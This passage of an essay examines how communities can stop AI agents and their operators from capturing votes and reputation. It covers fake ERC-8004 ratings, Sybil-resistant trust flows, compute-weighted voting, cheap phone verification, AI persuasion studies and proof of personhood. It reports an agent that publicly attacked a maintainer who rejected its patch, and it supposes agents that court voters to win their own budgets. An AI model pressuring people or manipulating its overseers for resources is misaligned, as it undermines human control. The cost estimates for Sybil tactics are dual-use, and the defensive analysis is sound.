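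Faking a record is even cheaper than buying one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback event on three blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026, including more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
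|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The software forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it can't tell when an owner does so from another wallet. According to *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise payments between agents, Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be innocent, since a company that sets up wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern. Other findings, which don't depend on the flags, are that more than 98% of feedback records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and that one perfect rating can lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90.

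According to the ERC-8004 standard itself, fake identities can inflate reputations, and it is left to others to build better scores from the public data. If a DAO gave voting weight to agents with high ERC-8004 ratings, someone could currently buy votes for a few cents by inflating those ratings.

### Which scores resist fake accounts

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked in 2005 whether any formula could prevent this. Their analysis is the theoretical work that Martin Florian cited as a reason not to be optimistic about reputation systems. They described a community as a graph, with a point for each account and a numbered arrow wherever one account trusts another. A reputation function takes the graph and gives each account a score.

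Cheng and Friedman called a function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows and treats no account as special. They proved that no useful symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks. An operator can create a fake copy of every member and reproduce every arrow between them. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same pattern around it as the original, so the function must give both the same score. The operator controls an account that ties for first place even though no real member has ever trusted it.

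The solution is to measure trust from an account that the community already knows to be honest. Suppose a founder trusts Ana at 10 and Ben at 6. Ana trusts an operator's account, X, at 2, and Ben trusts it at 1. The operator then creates 100 fake accounts, and X and each fake account trust each other at 100.

| How the community scores X | Before the fakes | After the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Total trust from all accounts | 3 | 10,003 |
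| Strongest single chain from the founder | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum flow from the founder | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, a chain's strength is that of its weakest arrow, so the best route to X runs through Ana and has a strength of 2. Maximum flow is the total amount of trust that can reach X through all the arrows at once. Everything the founder sends must pass through Ana's arrow or Ben's, which can carry 3 in total. The operator can't increase that amount by building anything beyond those two arrows.

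Cheng and Friedman showed that maximum flow can still be manipulated, though to a lesser extent. If some of Ben's score came through X, the operator could remove X's arrow toward Ben and overtake him in the ranking. The strongest-chain score prevents this, because anyone whose best chain runs through X already scores no higher than X.

The theorem covers only the score of a single account, but a community that votes also needs to limit the combined score of an operator's accounts. In the example, each of the 100 fake accounts also has a maximum flow of 3, since the founder's trust can pass through X to any one of them. If scores became votes, the operator's 101 accounts would have 303 votes in total. To limit the operator to 3 votes regardless of the number of accounts, the community would have to calculate a single flow to all accounts together. *AgentValve* applies the same principle to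 payments, so that fake identities can't raise the total that honest agents extend to an attacker's part of the network.

This protection has a political drawback, since someone has to choose the founder, and members close to the founder gain influence. It also depends on Ana's judgment. An agent that does 500 good reviews for Ana may honestly earn an arrow of 10 from her, and no formula will prevent that.

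### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters misconduct only if the offender has to keep it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled this problem as repeated meetings between strangers who can either cooperate or cheat. If new names are free, a cheat can always return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this by treating every newcomer badly for a while, so that a cheat loses something by starting over. Friedman and Resnick proved that, as long as names are free, no other arrangement can do substantially better. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, which is the social cost in the title.

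Suppose good standing in the example community brings $20 a week in paid tasks, and a member can cheat once for $200. If new accounts get tasks immediately, a member always profits by cheating and then opening a new account. If new accounts get none for 11 weeks, a member who does this gives up $220 to gain $200 and would do better to stay honest.

Agents undermine this arithmetic because an operator can open a new account every week and leave it to age. After 11 weeks a mature account is always ready, so the operator can cheat for $200 every week without waiting. A waiting period therefore works much less well against someone who can age many accounts at once than against someone who has to wait each time. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which exclude poorer people, and giving each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced. The second option would stop operators from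 stockpiling accounts, but it requires a way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a good reputation also creates temptation. In its model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business, so it has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of recovering, exceeds what it could take today. In the example, an income of $20 a week comes to $1,040 a year. A $50,000 grant is worth 48 years of that income, so fear of losing its reputation won't stop the agent from stealing the grant.

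A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct can make up some of the difference. Gatta and colleagues warn that a larger deposit makes honest work more expensive and can reduce the effort an agent puts into it. A deposit large enough to protect a $50,000 decision would drive away most volunteers.

### When an agent shapes its own electorate

An agent without a vote can still benefit from reputation, because members may vote to give it things. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a system in which people decide, one period at a time, whether an agent may keep running. Verified humans pledge a special currency, which the agent cannot hold, for or against it. The software takes the square root of each pledge, adds the roots on each side and squares each total. If support exceeds opposition by a fixed margin, the agent receives a budget of computing power, up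 to a ceiling set by outside safety tests.

Taking the square root of each pledge favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who pledge 4 each count for (5 × 2)², or 100, while one objector who pledges 36 counts for only 36. But people base their pledges partly on the agent's past behaviour, which the agent controls. It can gain more resources in one vote by performing well where members are watching or by persuading them directly, then use those resources to do more visible work before the next vote.

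A small change in opinion can shift the result a great deal here. If five people support the agent and five oppose it, each pledging 4, the result is 100 to 100. If the agent wins over one objector, the result becomes 144 to 64.

Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem of their design. They define a system as robust if shifting people's opinions by up to a given amount can't change the decision, but they have no proof that any system of this kind is robust. They suggest judging harm by checked outcomes instead of members' feelings, and keeping the agent's daily work separate from its governance. Judging by outcomes works best where the outcome is clear, such as whether a treasury lost money. They rate content moderation poorly on this point because people disagree about whether a moderator did harm.

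The paper contains no experiment, but a real incident provides a crude example. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a patch that an agent had submitted. Willison (2026) describes how the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh called it an attempt to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. He made the attack public and seems to have lost nothing. A friendlier agent that spent a year helping the people who decide on its access would be much harder to resist, and it might not be doing anything wrong.

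### Remedies and their costs

**Giving agents no score** removes the reward for openly using them to farm a record. The model rule does this by giving no votes to points that an agent controls. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* covers a related proposal from Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who wants platforms to strip public credit from people who abuse security reporting and to limit reports from new users. The drawback is that honest operators get nothing for declaring their agents, so some will submit the work under their own names. Rules on credit and signatures then have to deal with that work.

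A site can rank agents separately from people. Metaculus, a forecasting site, lets bots make predictions but labels their accounts and by default leaves them out of the community forecast. It also runs tournaments in which bots compete for separate prizes, and it has had experienced human forecasters answer the same questions for comparison. Operators still get recognition, so they have a reason to declare their agents. Forecasting suits this arrangement unusually well because events eventually show whether each prediction was right, whereas ranking bots fairly on an encyclopedia would be much harder.

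**Non-transferable scores.** *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer's proposal for his own registry, permanently ties each agent's identity to one account so that a buyer can't inherit its reputation. The developer acknowledges that this ends resale and makes legitimate transfers harder. However, an operator can still sell the account's private key. The proposal also halves the quality score of an agent with only one review and gives full credit at 1,024 reviews. At the median cost per review that Xiong and colleagues found, 1,024 fake reviews would cost about $56 on Ethereum and $3 on Base.

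**Decay.** Some communities reduce scores over time, which makes a dormant account a poor purchase. If scores lose 5% a month, a member's score levels off at 20 times their monthly earnings, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. A volunteer who earns 20 points a month levels off at 400, and an agent that earns 2,000 levels off at 40,000, so the agent keeps its hundredfold lead. Decay also hurts volunteers who take breaks, since six months away removes about a quarter of their score. A monthly limit on points restrains agents more. If nobody can earn more than 100 a month, reaching 4,000 takes humans and agents at least 40 months, even without decay. However, the limit frustrates the most dedicated volunteers, and an operator can get around it by running more accounts.

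**Human vouching.** Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, admits people by invitation and publishes who invited whom, so moderators can trace a group of bad accounts to its source. A community could go further and take points from members whose recruits cheat. This would make members careful, but it would also shut out people who don't know a member, and an agent could still politely ask for an invitation. Kai Gritun's email to Lawson was close to such a request. Limiting each member to two or three invitations a year would at least keep one careless member from admitting many bad accounts.

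None of these measures removes the need to know who is behind an account. If a community must keep reputation voting, the monthly limit combined with human vouching is probably the strongest measure, since an operator would need many accounts and a member willing to vouch for each. A community would do better to stop turning reputation into votes if it can choose its voting rule.

### Track records without votes

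Denying agents a reputation has drawbacks. Members who use an agent's security reviews need to know how often it has been wrong, and a new agent with no history may be more dangerous than an old one with a known weakness. Operators would also have less reason to improve their agents if good work went unrecorded.

This is a good argument for keeping records, but the records don't need to give agents votes. A restaurant's hygiene rating helps customers decide where to eat without giving the owner a seat on the council. The example community could publish how many of an agent's reviews members later found to be mistaken, without giving the agent any points.

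Such a record has to be better than most current ones. Xiong and colleagues list four conditions for a trustworthy score: ratings must be comparable with each other, no single rating should be able to move the total, each rating must come from an interaction that others can verify, and faking or destroying a reputation must be expensive. ERC-8004 feedback currently fails all four. A community that already keeps a public log of accepted and rejected work can meet most of these conditions by linking each entry to the work.

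The record should also show when the agent's operator, underlying model or main instructions changed, and count results separately from that date. Otherwise, an agent could keep 200 good reviews earned with last year's model after switching to a different one. Members have to rely on the operator to report changes of instructions honestly, so they should give less weight to a record when a lot of money is at stake.

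A published record will still influence votes, because members will listen to an agent that has usually been right. That is reasonable when the vote is about a bug, but more worrying when it is about the agent's own access or budget. For those decisions, members could rely on a record compiled by someone other than the operator, and let the agent answer questions but not campaign.

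## Stopping computing power from turning into influence

An operator who can't buy votes or build a good reputation can still buy computing power. A few networks give votes for computing power. Elsewhere, an operator can use it to run many accounts or to produce more and better arguments than members can answer.

### Votes in proportion to computing power

In Bitcoin's 2008 white paper, an author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described its way of reaching agreement as "one-CPU-one-vote", a CPU being a computer's main processor. These votes settle which record of payments everyone accepts. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the record. If two versions exist, miners build on the one that took more computing work. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address because anyone with many addresses could have won.

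The rule works for a ledger because miners mostly decide the order of valid payments. The software rejects a forged payment no matter how much computing power went into it. A treasury vote has no such check, and Nakamoto's argument gives no reason why the owner of 1,000 processors should decide how a community spends its money.

Gonka, a blockchain network that supplies AI computing, bases governance votes on computing power. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, only hosts, the participants who contribute computing, can vote. Hosts prove their capacity in short tests by running AI models with random settings, and a press release on TechBullion calls the result "one-compute-unit-one-vote". According to Gonka's account of its coin distribution, hosts' votes also control a pool of 120 million coins, so they affect much more than technical settings.

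Computing alone no longer gives a host its full weight. After a grace period of about six months, 20% of a host's votes are active automatically, and the host must lock up coins to activate the rest. A host whose verified work is worth 1,000 votes and who deposits half the required coins has:

200 + ½ × 800 = 600 votes

The host can lose this deposit for returning invalid results or going offline. The FAQ lists no penalty for how a host votes, so a host that voted to empty the pool would apparently keep its deposit.

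An operator might also be able to rent machines after a ballot opens and still vote in it. Under Gonka's *Voting on Proposals*, voters have 48 hours and must have voting power when the ballot closes. The software recalculates power about once a day, and new hosts have none during the first of these periods. Fixing each host's voting power before the ballot opens would prevent machines rented later from counting.

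Gonka's main safeguard is three validators, computers that confirm transactions, run by the project team. The software gives them about a third as many votes as everyone else combined, or about 25% of the total (0.33334 / 1.33334). Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* describes this as too little to pass or veto a proposal alone, but under the network's counting rules that is true only when turnout is high. A veto needs just over 33.4% of the votes cast, so the team can veto alone whenever turnout is below about 75%. If turnout is 40%, the team's 25% is a majority of the votes cast. The arrangement will probably stop a hostile newcomer, but it gives the team votes it didn't earn through computing. It ends automatically once the network reaches a certain size.

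Bittensor also rewards work on AI, but computing power brings no votes there. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that, as of mid-2026, the network has no on-chain voting. Three keyholders from the Opentensor Foundation authorise every major change. Bittensor has removed an earlier body, the Senate, which admitted only participants with more than 2% of all staked tokens. A planned replacement would have up to 32 reviewers. Half would qualify by the tokens staked with them and half by owning the most valuable subnets, which are separate markets within the network. A proposal approved by the three keyholders would take effect unless at least 51% of reviewers voted against it in time. An operator could still turn computing power into influence by spending its earnings on stake, but the defences against buying votes also apply to that.

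A ban on agents' votes would have little effect in a network like Gonka, because the software verifies a machine's work but doesn't check who decided its vote. Other communities can avoid the problem by paying for computing with money rather than votes.

### The price of 101 accounts

Most communities give no votes for computing power, so an operator has to use it to run accounts that vote. If each account gets one vote, outvoting the example community's 100 usual voters takes 101 accounts, which cost $505 at an assumed $5 each.

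Real prices are usually much lower. Many sites ask a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks what vendors charge for verifications on more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

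| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Price of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $327.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $497.93 |

Only Japanese numbers come close to the assumed price. If a community accepts numbers from any country, an agent can buy them at the lowest price in the table.

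When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the worse vendor charged the average American price for every attempt, an operator would need about 481 attempts to get 101 accounts. That would cost $125, which is still little for someone trying to win a $50,000 grant.

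These prices cover only the phone check. An operator who wants the accounts to look like members must also pay for computing to give each one a plausible history. Accounts used only to vote may not need a history, since voting takes one action and no conversation.

A community can raise the price somewhat by refusing virtual numbers. Business services issue these numbers cheaply, and the numbers often carry data that identifies their origin, whereas a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's. The strictest check would also exclude members who rely on a virtual number for privacy. SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, where buyers must show photo identification, but a community can't change those laws.

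### Who was behind the agents on Moltbook

Nearly free registration let people create many agents each on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. The site's rules allowed each person only one agent, according to teiss' *Moltbook data leak exposes API tokens, private messages and weak authentication controls*, but the software didn't enforce the limit.

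The average could be the same whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, roughly 12% of those registered. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.99% of the 106,916 accounts on the social network X that owners had linked to their agents had a single agent.

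These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wiz counted every registration, including idle ones, and one person can have several X accounts. Active accounts may therefore have been spread much more evenly across owners than the 88-to-1 ratio suggests. In an election, though, idle accounts would be a serious threat, because their owner could activate them all on the last day.

Activity could also be concentrated in a few accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or about 32%, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests one script working through a list. However, their comments were more varied than ordinary ones, which might mean several people were involved. A single operator could also produce that variety by giving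 each account different instructions. The four accounts' share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

This flood probably didn't win much approval. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.3% of all comments on Moltbook received no upvotes. But the lack of upvotes may have had little to do with quality, since most agents followed a checklist that included commenting but, at first, not voting.

The same checklist provides some evidence about which limits work. When Moltbook introduced rate limits and content filters, the agents' activity changed immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. A community that wants a quota should therefore build it into its software instead of asking agents to respect it. However, this evidence comes mostly from agents that were following the site's instructions, and an operator who wants to win a vote will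 look for a way around any limit.

### What quotas miss

1F916, a forum whose members are all AI agents, has unusually strict quotas. Each agent may make one post and 20 comments a day and cast 50 votes. The reason given in the forum's constitution is that "agents have infinite throughput; a society requires choice." The forum also blocks near-duplicates and forbids agents to vote for themselves.

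An agent's identity on the forum is only a secret key, which the forum issues at registration without requiring an email address or a human sponsor. An operator can therefore get another full set of quotas by registering again.

| Keys | Posts a day | Comments a day | Votes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 500 |
| 101 | 101 | 2,020 | 5,050 |

The ban on voting for oneself doesn't help much either. An operator with ten keys can publish one post from each and have the other nine keys vote for it. This uses only 90 of the operator's 500 votes, leaving 410 to promote posts by others.

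Quotas are even less effective in a formal ballot. If each account may vote once on a proposal, the operator needs only one vote from each of 101 accounts, so a limit of 50 a day has no effect. Lowering the limit to one vote a day would still let all 101 accounts vote, and it would prevent honest members from voting in two ballots on the same day.

The forum's quotas are still useful because they stop a badly configured agent from filling the site by accident. They matter less for the forum's survival than they would elsewhere, since a human controls the domain and the passwords and can veto any decision. An operator with 10,000 keys could dominate the discussion but not take over the forum.

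### Winning the argument

The Zurich experiment suggested that agents can win people over in an online forum. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its four experiments, with 6,923 participants in total, compared AI systems with people who had incentives to persuade, including cash prizes of up to £1,000.

In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The table shows how much more each kind of human persuader moved opinion than the unrelated chat did, and how much further the AI systems moved it than the humans.

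| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's additional shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

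The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose 70 of the example community's 100 voters oppose a grant, and someone discusses it with each of them. At these rates, a human campaigner would end up with between 47 and 54 votes, and an agent with about 64. An agent probably couldn't do much better than this, because the participants had agreed to take part, answered straight after the conversation and heard nobody argue the other side. Community members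 can ignore the message, ask a friend or read a reply in the forum.

A separate experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading participants to give real money to Save the Children. This makes it harder to dismiss the other results as changes only in what people say. Still, it is easier to persuade people to give to a well-known charity than to approve a payment to a stranger, and no experiment in the study involved a binding vote.

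These findings suggest that a community could limit the length and speed of agents' messages. But an agent held to human limits would still match a coached debating champion and be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker. An operator with enough computing power could also have the agent hold 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes each at the same time. One person would need about 233 hours to hold them.

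Forbidding agents to contact members privately about an open ballot would be more useful. An agent could still argue in the forum, where opponents can answer it and everyone reads the same claims. The rule would be hard to enforce against hidden agents, but a member who received an unwanted message could publish it.

### Flooding a decision with comments

Decision-makers may also respond to how many people seem to hold a view, whatever their arguments. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered a plan to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters by charging fees on them. An item on the board's agenda normally attracts only a handful of comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails against this plan. It rejected the plan 7 to 5. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments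 Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

The headline overstates what the investigation established. CiviClick offers AI help with writing messages, but it's unclear how the campaign used it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the emails may have come from real opponents who accepted a suggested text. An email a resident chose to send is much less troubling than one sent in their name without permission, even if AI wrote both.

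The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders to find out which kind it had received. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the result is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the supposed senders knowing nothing about their emails, and people who had never written may have been more likely to reply. State lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports.

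The emails' effect on the decision is equally uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments had opposed the plan. Ten days after the vote, Orange County's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credited more than 250 people who had spoken against the plan. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small effect could have mattered, but nobody has shown that the emails had any effect.

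A community can protect itself by giving no weight to the number of comments. If 20,000 messages contain six different arguments, the people deciding need to answer only those six. When numbers matter, for example in a petition, someone should check a random sample before the decision. The sample has to be large enough to allow for people who don't reply. If only one in 20 replies, getting 100 replies means writing to 2,000 people.

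### Choosing a limit

The available limits restrain different things, and an operator has a different way around each.

| Limit | What it restrains | How an operator can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota per account | Floods from one account | Open more accounts |
| Quota per operator | The total from agents with a known operator | Hide who runs them |
| Quota per human | The total from one person | Pay or recruit other people |
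| Fee | Large numbers of low-value actions | Pay it when the decision is worth more |
| Refundable deposit | Misconduct that members can detect | Avoid detection and get the money back |
| Prior approval | Openly run bulk actions | Act without asking |

A quota per operator works like the shared budget that Tomašev and colleagues propose for each user's agents. It fits the model rule well, because a human member must already register each agent. But like the cap on agents' votes, it doesn't cover agents that nobody declares.

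An advantage of fees is that they don't require anyone to know who is behind an account, but a vote is usually worth far more to someone trying to capture a decision than to an ordinary member. Suppose the example community charges for each vote on a $50,000 grant. If the grant would benefit all 1,000 members equally, each gains $50, so a member who votes only for personal benefit won't pay more than that, even if certain of casting the deciding vote. An operator who would receive the whole grant and needs 101 votes can pay up to $495 for each. Any fee between $50 and $495 therefore keeps these members from voting and still leaves the operator with a profit.

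The fee also makes capture easier if it leads members to stop voting. At $100 a vote, the operator would need $10,100 to outvote 100 people. If half of them stopped voting, the operator would need only 51 accounts, which would cost $5,100. Many people vote out of duty and would pay a dollar or two, but a fee that small would add only about $100 or $200 to the operator's costs. Members also differ in what they can afford, so even a modest fee shifts the electorate towards richer people.

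Small payments make more sense for routine requests than for votes. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* describes AgentKit, a tool from the identity company World that works with a system in which agents make tiny payments, partly to limit how many requests they send. World adds proof that a unique human stands behind each agent because, it argues, payment alone doesn't reveal who is paying. The company sells that proof, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a small fee would do little to stop one person from casting many votes, since 101 votes at one cent each cost $1.01.

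A deposit that the community returns when reviewers accept the work is fairer than a submission fee. With a $5 deposit, a volunteer whose work passes 90% of the time loses an average of 50 cents per submission, while an operator whose automated reports pass 2% of the time loses $4.90. This protects reviewers from floods of bad work, but an agent whose work is good gets its money back and can keep earning reputation.

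Deposits on votes are a much weaker defense. If each account had to deposit $100 for a week, 101 accounts would tie up $10,100. At 5% annual interest, that costs the operator less than $10 unless someone proves the accounts are fake, but some members won't have $100 to spare.

The deposit is more useful for starting a ballot, which few members need to do often. Gonka requires 500 of its coins for an ordinary proposal and destroys them if voters veto it. Gonka's FAQ says the coin has no official exchange listing, but DEX Screener's *Wrapped Gonka* showed a version trading at about $0.16 in August 2026, which would value the deposit at roughly $81. That might discourage a stream of frivolous proposals, but not someone asking for $50,000. A poor member with a good idea would need a sponsor.

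Prior approval, like Debian's request that people discuss bulk actions first, works best for visible work. It lets members refuse 300 automated bug reports before anyone has to read them. It also simplifies enforcement, because moderators can remove an unapproved batch without proving that its author meant harm. However, somebody has to handle the requests, and an operator who plans to cheat in a ballot won't submit one.

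A limit on total submissions from all new accounts avoids the main weakness of individual quotas, which is that an operator can get around them by opening more accounts. If reviewers have ten hours a week and each submission takes 15 minutes, they can review 40. The community could reserve ten of those reviews for accounts less than three months old. An operator with 1,000 new accounts would then have at most ten submissions reviewed each week. Those accounts could still take all ten reviews and keep real newcomers out, so the community should choose among waiting submissions by usefulness or a member's recommendation rather than by lottery, which would favour whoever had the most accounts.

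A shared ceiling doesn't work for voting, because turning away the 101st voter would exclude a person with as much right to vote as the first hundred. One vote per human limits an operator without limiting anyone else's vote, but it requires proof of personhood.

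## Checking that each voter is one human being

A community that gives each human one vote needs to know that a human runs each account, has no second account, is a member, and personally decided how to vote. Proof of personhood doesn't establish all of these, though people often treat it as if it did. An operator could register with a genuine passport, open no other account, and let an agent decide every vote.

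### What each method can establish

| Method | A human runs the account | The human has no second account | The human is a member | The human made this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | Only at registration | Yes, if nobody can hold two of the documents | No | No |
| Biometrics | Only at the scan | Yes, apart from matching errors | No | No |
| Vouching by acquaintances | Yes, if they know the person offline | Weakly | Yes, if the acquaintances are members | No |
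| Simultaneous tests or meetings | Only at the test or meeting | Yes, with rare exceptions | No | No |

Government documents are useful because officials have already checked the holder's identity. A photo of a document is much weaker evidence. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that is harder to fake and that software can verify. But a dual national may have two passports, so the community needs a type of document that each person has only one of.

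Biometric systems measure part of the body, such as a fingerprint or an iris. To find duplicates, the software must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so mistakes become more common as the system grows. Suppose one comparison in a million wrongly finds a match. With *n* people enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a biometric check wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, the chance of wrongly matching a new applicant to someone already registered is about 0.1% in a community of 1,000 people, 63% in a system with a million, and almost 100% in one with ten million. A worldwide system therefore needs far more precise measurements than a small community does. Accuracy can also differ between demographic groups.

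Vouching works well for showing that someone exists but is worse at finding duplicates. As Adler and colleagues point out, a person with several separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. Douceur's objection also applies, since a few false accounts inside the system can vouch for more.

Simultaneous tests and meetings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in person and each receives one anonymous token. Parties in different cities must happen at the same time, and each city has to trust the others not to hand out extra tokens. An online test requires no travel, but it keeps agents out only as long as AI systems can't pass it.

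### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder show that they are a person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues describe what any such system must do and leave open whether the issuer relies on documents, biometrics or vouching.

Suppose Ana applies to an issuer, such as a government office, for a credential. The issuer checks that she is a real person and hasn't applied before. Her phone then stores the credential. The issuer can cross her identity number off a list without recording which credential she received.

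When Ana joins a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the website check that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows only that the person registering has a valid credential and that it hasn't been used to register there before.

To enforce that limit, the phone can calculate a separate pseudonym for each website:

pseudonym = H(secret, website)

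Here *H* is a scrambling function that nobody can practically reverse, and the secret never leaves Ana's phone. The same secret and website always produce the same pseudonym, so the website can spot a second registration. A different website produces an unrelated pseudonym, so two websites can't work out that they share a user, even if they compare records with the issuer. A community could also include the ballot's number in the calculation. Each person could then vote once per ballot without anyone linking their votes across ballots, but the community would need another way to keep out members it had suspended.

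If Ana breaks a website's rules, the website can block her pseudonym, and she can't return under a new one. Cancelling a lost or stolen credential is harder, because an issuer that never recorded which credential Ana received doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry dates, so that a stolen credential soon stops working. But if replacements are too easy to get, people can collect several credentials.

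In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Tobin South, a co-author of the paper, says these credentials let you "prove you are human without revealing anything else about your identity". The proof shows only that an issuer once accepted someone as human, so an agent with access to Ana's phone could produce the same proof.

### One issuer or several

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that each give a person at most one credential, because a single issuer would have too much power. This suits a social network, where a person with five accounts does limited harm, but is poorly suited to a ballot. If the example community accepted credentials from five issuers, 21 people with five credentials each could cast 105 votes and defeat the 100 members who normally vote.

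A community that wants exactly one vote per person needs a single issuer, or several that check together for duplicates. A single issuer could refuse someone a vote. Its staff could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the zero-knowledge proofs would hide this because they reveal nothing about the holders. Outside audits of the number of credentials would help, but the community would have to trust the auditors.

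Newer designs try to reduce the information that such a system exposes. Scrambling members' identity numbers isn't enough to hide them, because an outsider can scramble every possible number and look for matches. Vozda, Peresini and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Uniqueness*, propose a registry for uses such as voting that combines an issuer's signed credential with a calculation split among several parties, so that no outsider can test guesses alone. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, would let people choose to prove attributes such as their age or institution, which could also help a community check membership. Both designs still rely on an issuer, and better cryptography can't reveal whether a member is following somebody's instructions.

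### World ID

World ID, part of the World project (originally Worldcoin), is the best-known biometric system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company that developed it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, converts the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who registered earlier. The person can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show websites that they have registered. The project announced in July 2024 that it had six million sign-ups.

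Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* covers a 2026 white paper by World. The company argues that without proof of personhood, influence goes to whoever can buy bots and accounts, and that limiting participation to humans reverses this. It also claims that proof of personhood protects privacy, since websites that can recognise humans have less reason to monitor them. Websites could also recognise agents that work for a real person instead of blocking all agents, which is the purpose of World's AgentKit. According to the company, neither government digital identity nor Apple's Face ID can provide proof of personhood.

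The privacy argument is plausible, and Adler and colleagues make a similar one. They also expect institutions without a better option to fall back on checks that reveal who people are. Their support isn't entirely independent, because several of them worked at OpenAI, although they say the paper endorses no particular system.

Biometric Update objects that the white paper ignores the biggest problem with World's pitch, which is that the company promises to give control back to individuals while trying to build one identity network for the whole world. Regulators have repeatedly challenged World's collection of iris data, although some have since lifted their restrictions. If someone's iris pattern is stolen, they can't change it as they would a password. World has published the Orb's design, but users can't easily verify that a particular Orb follows it.

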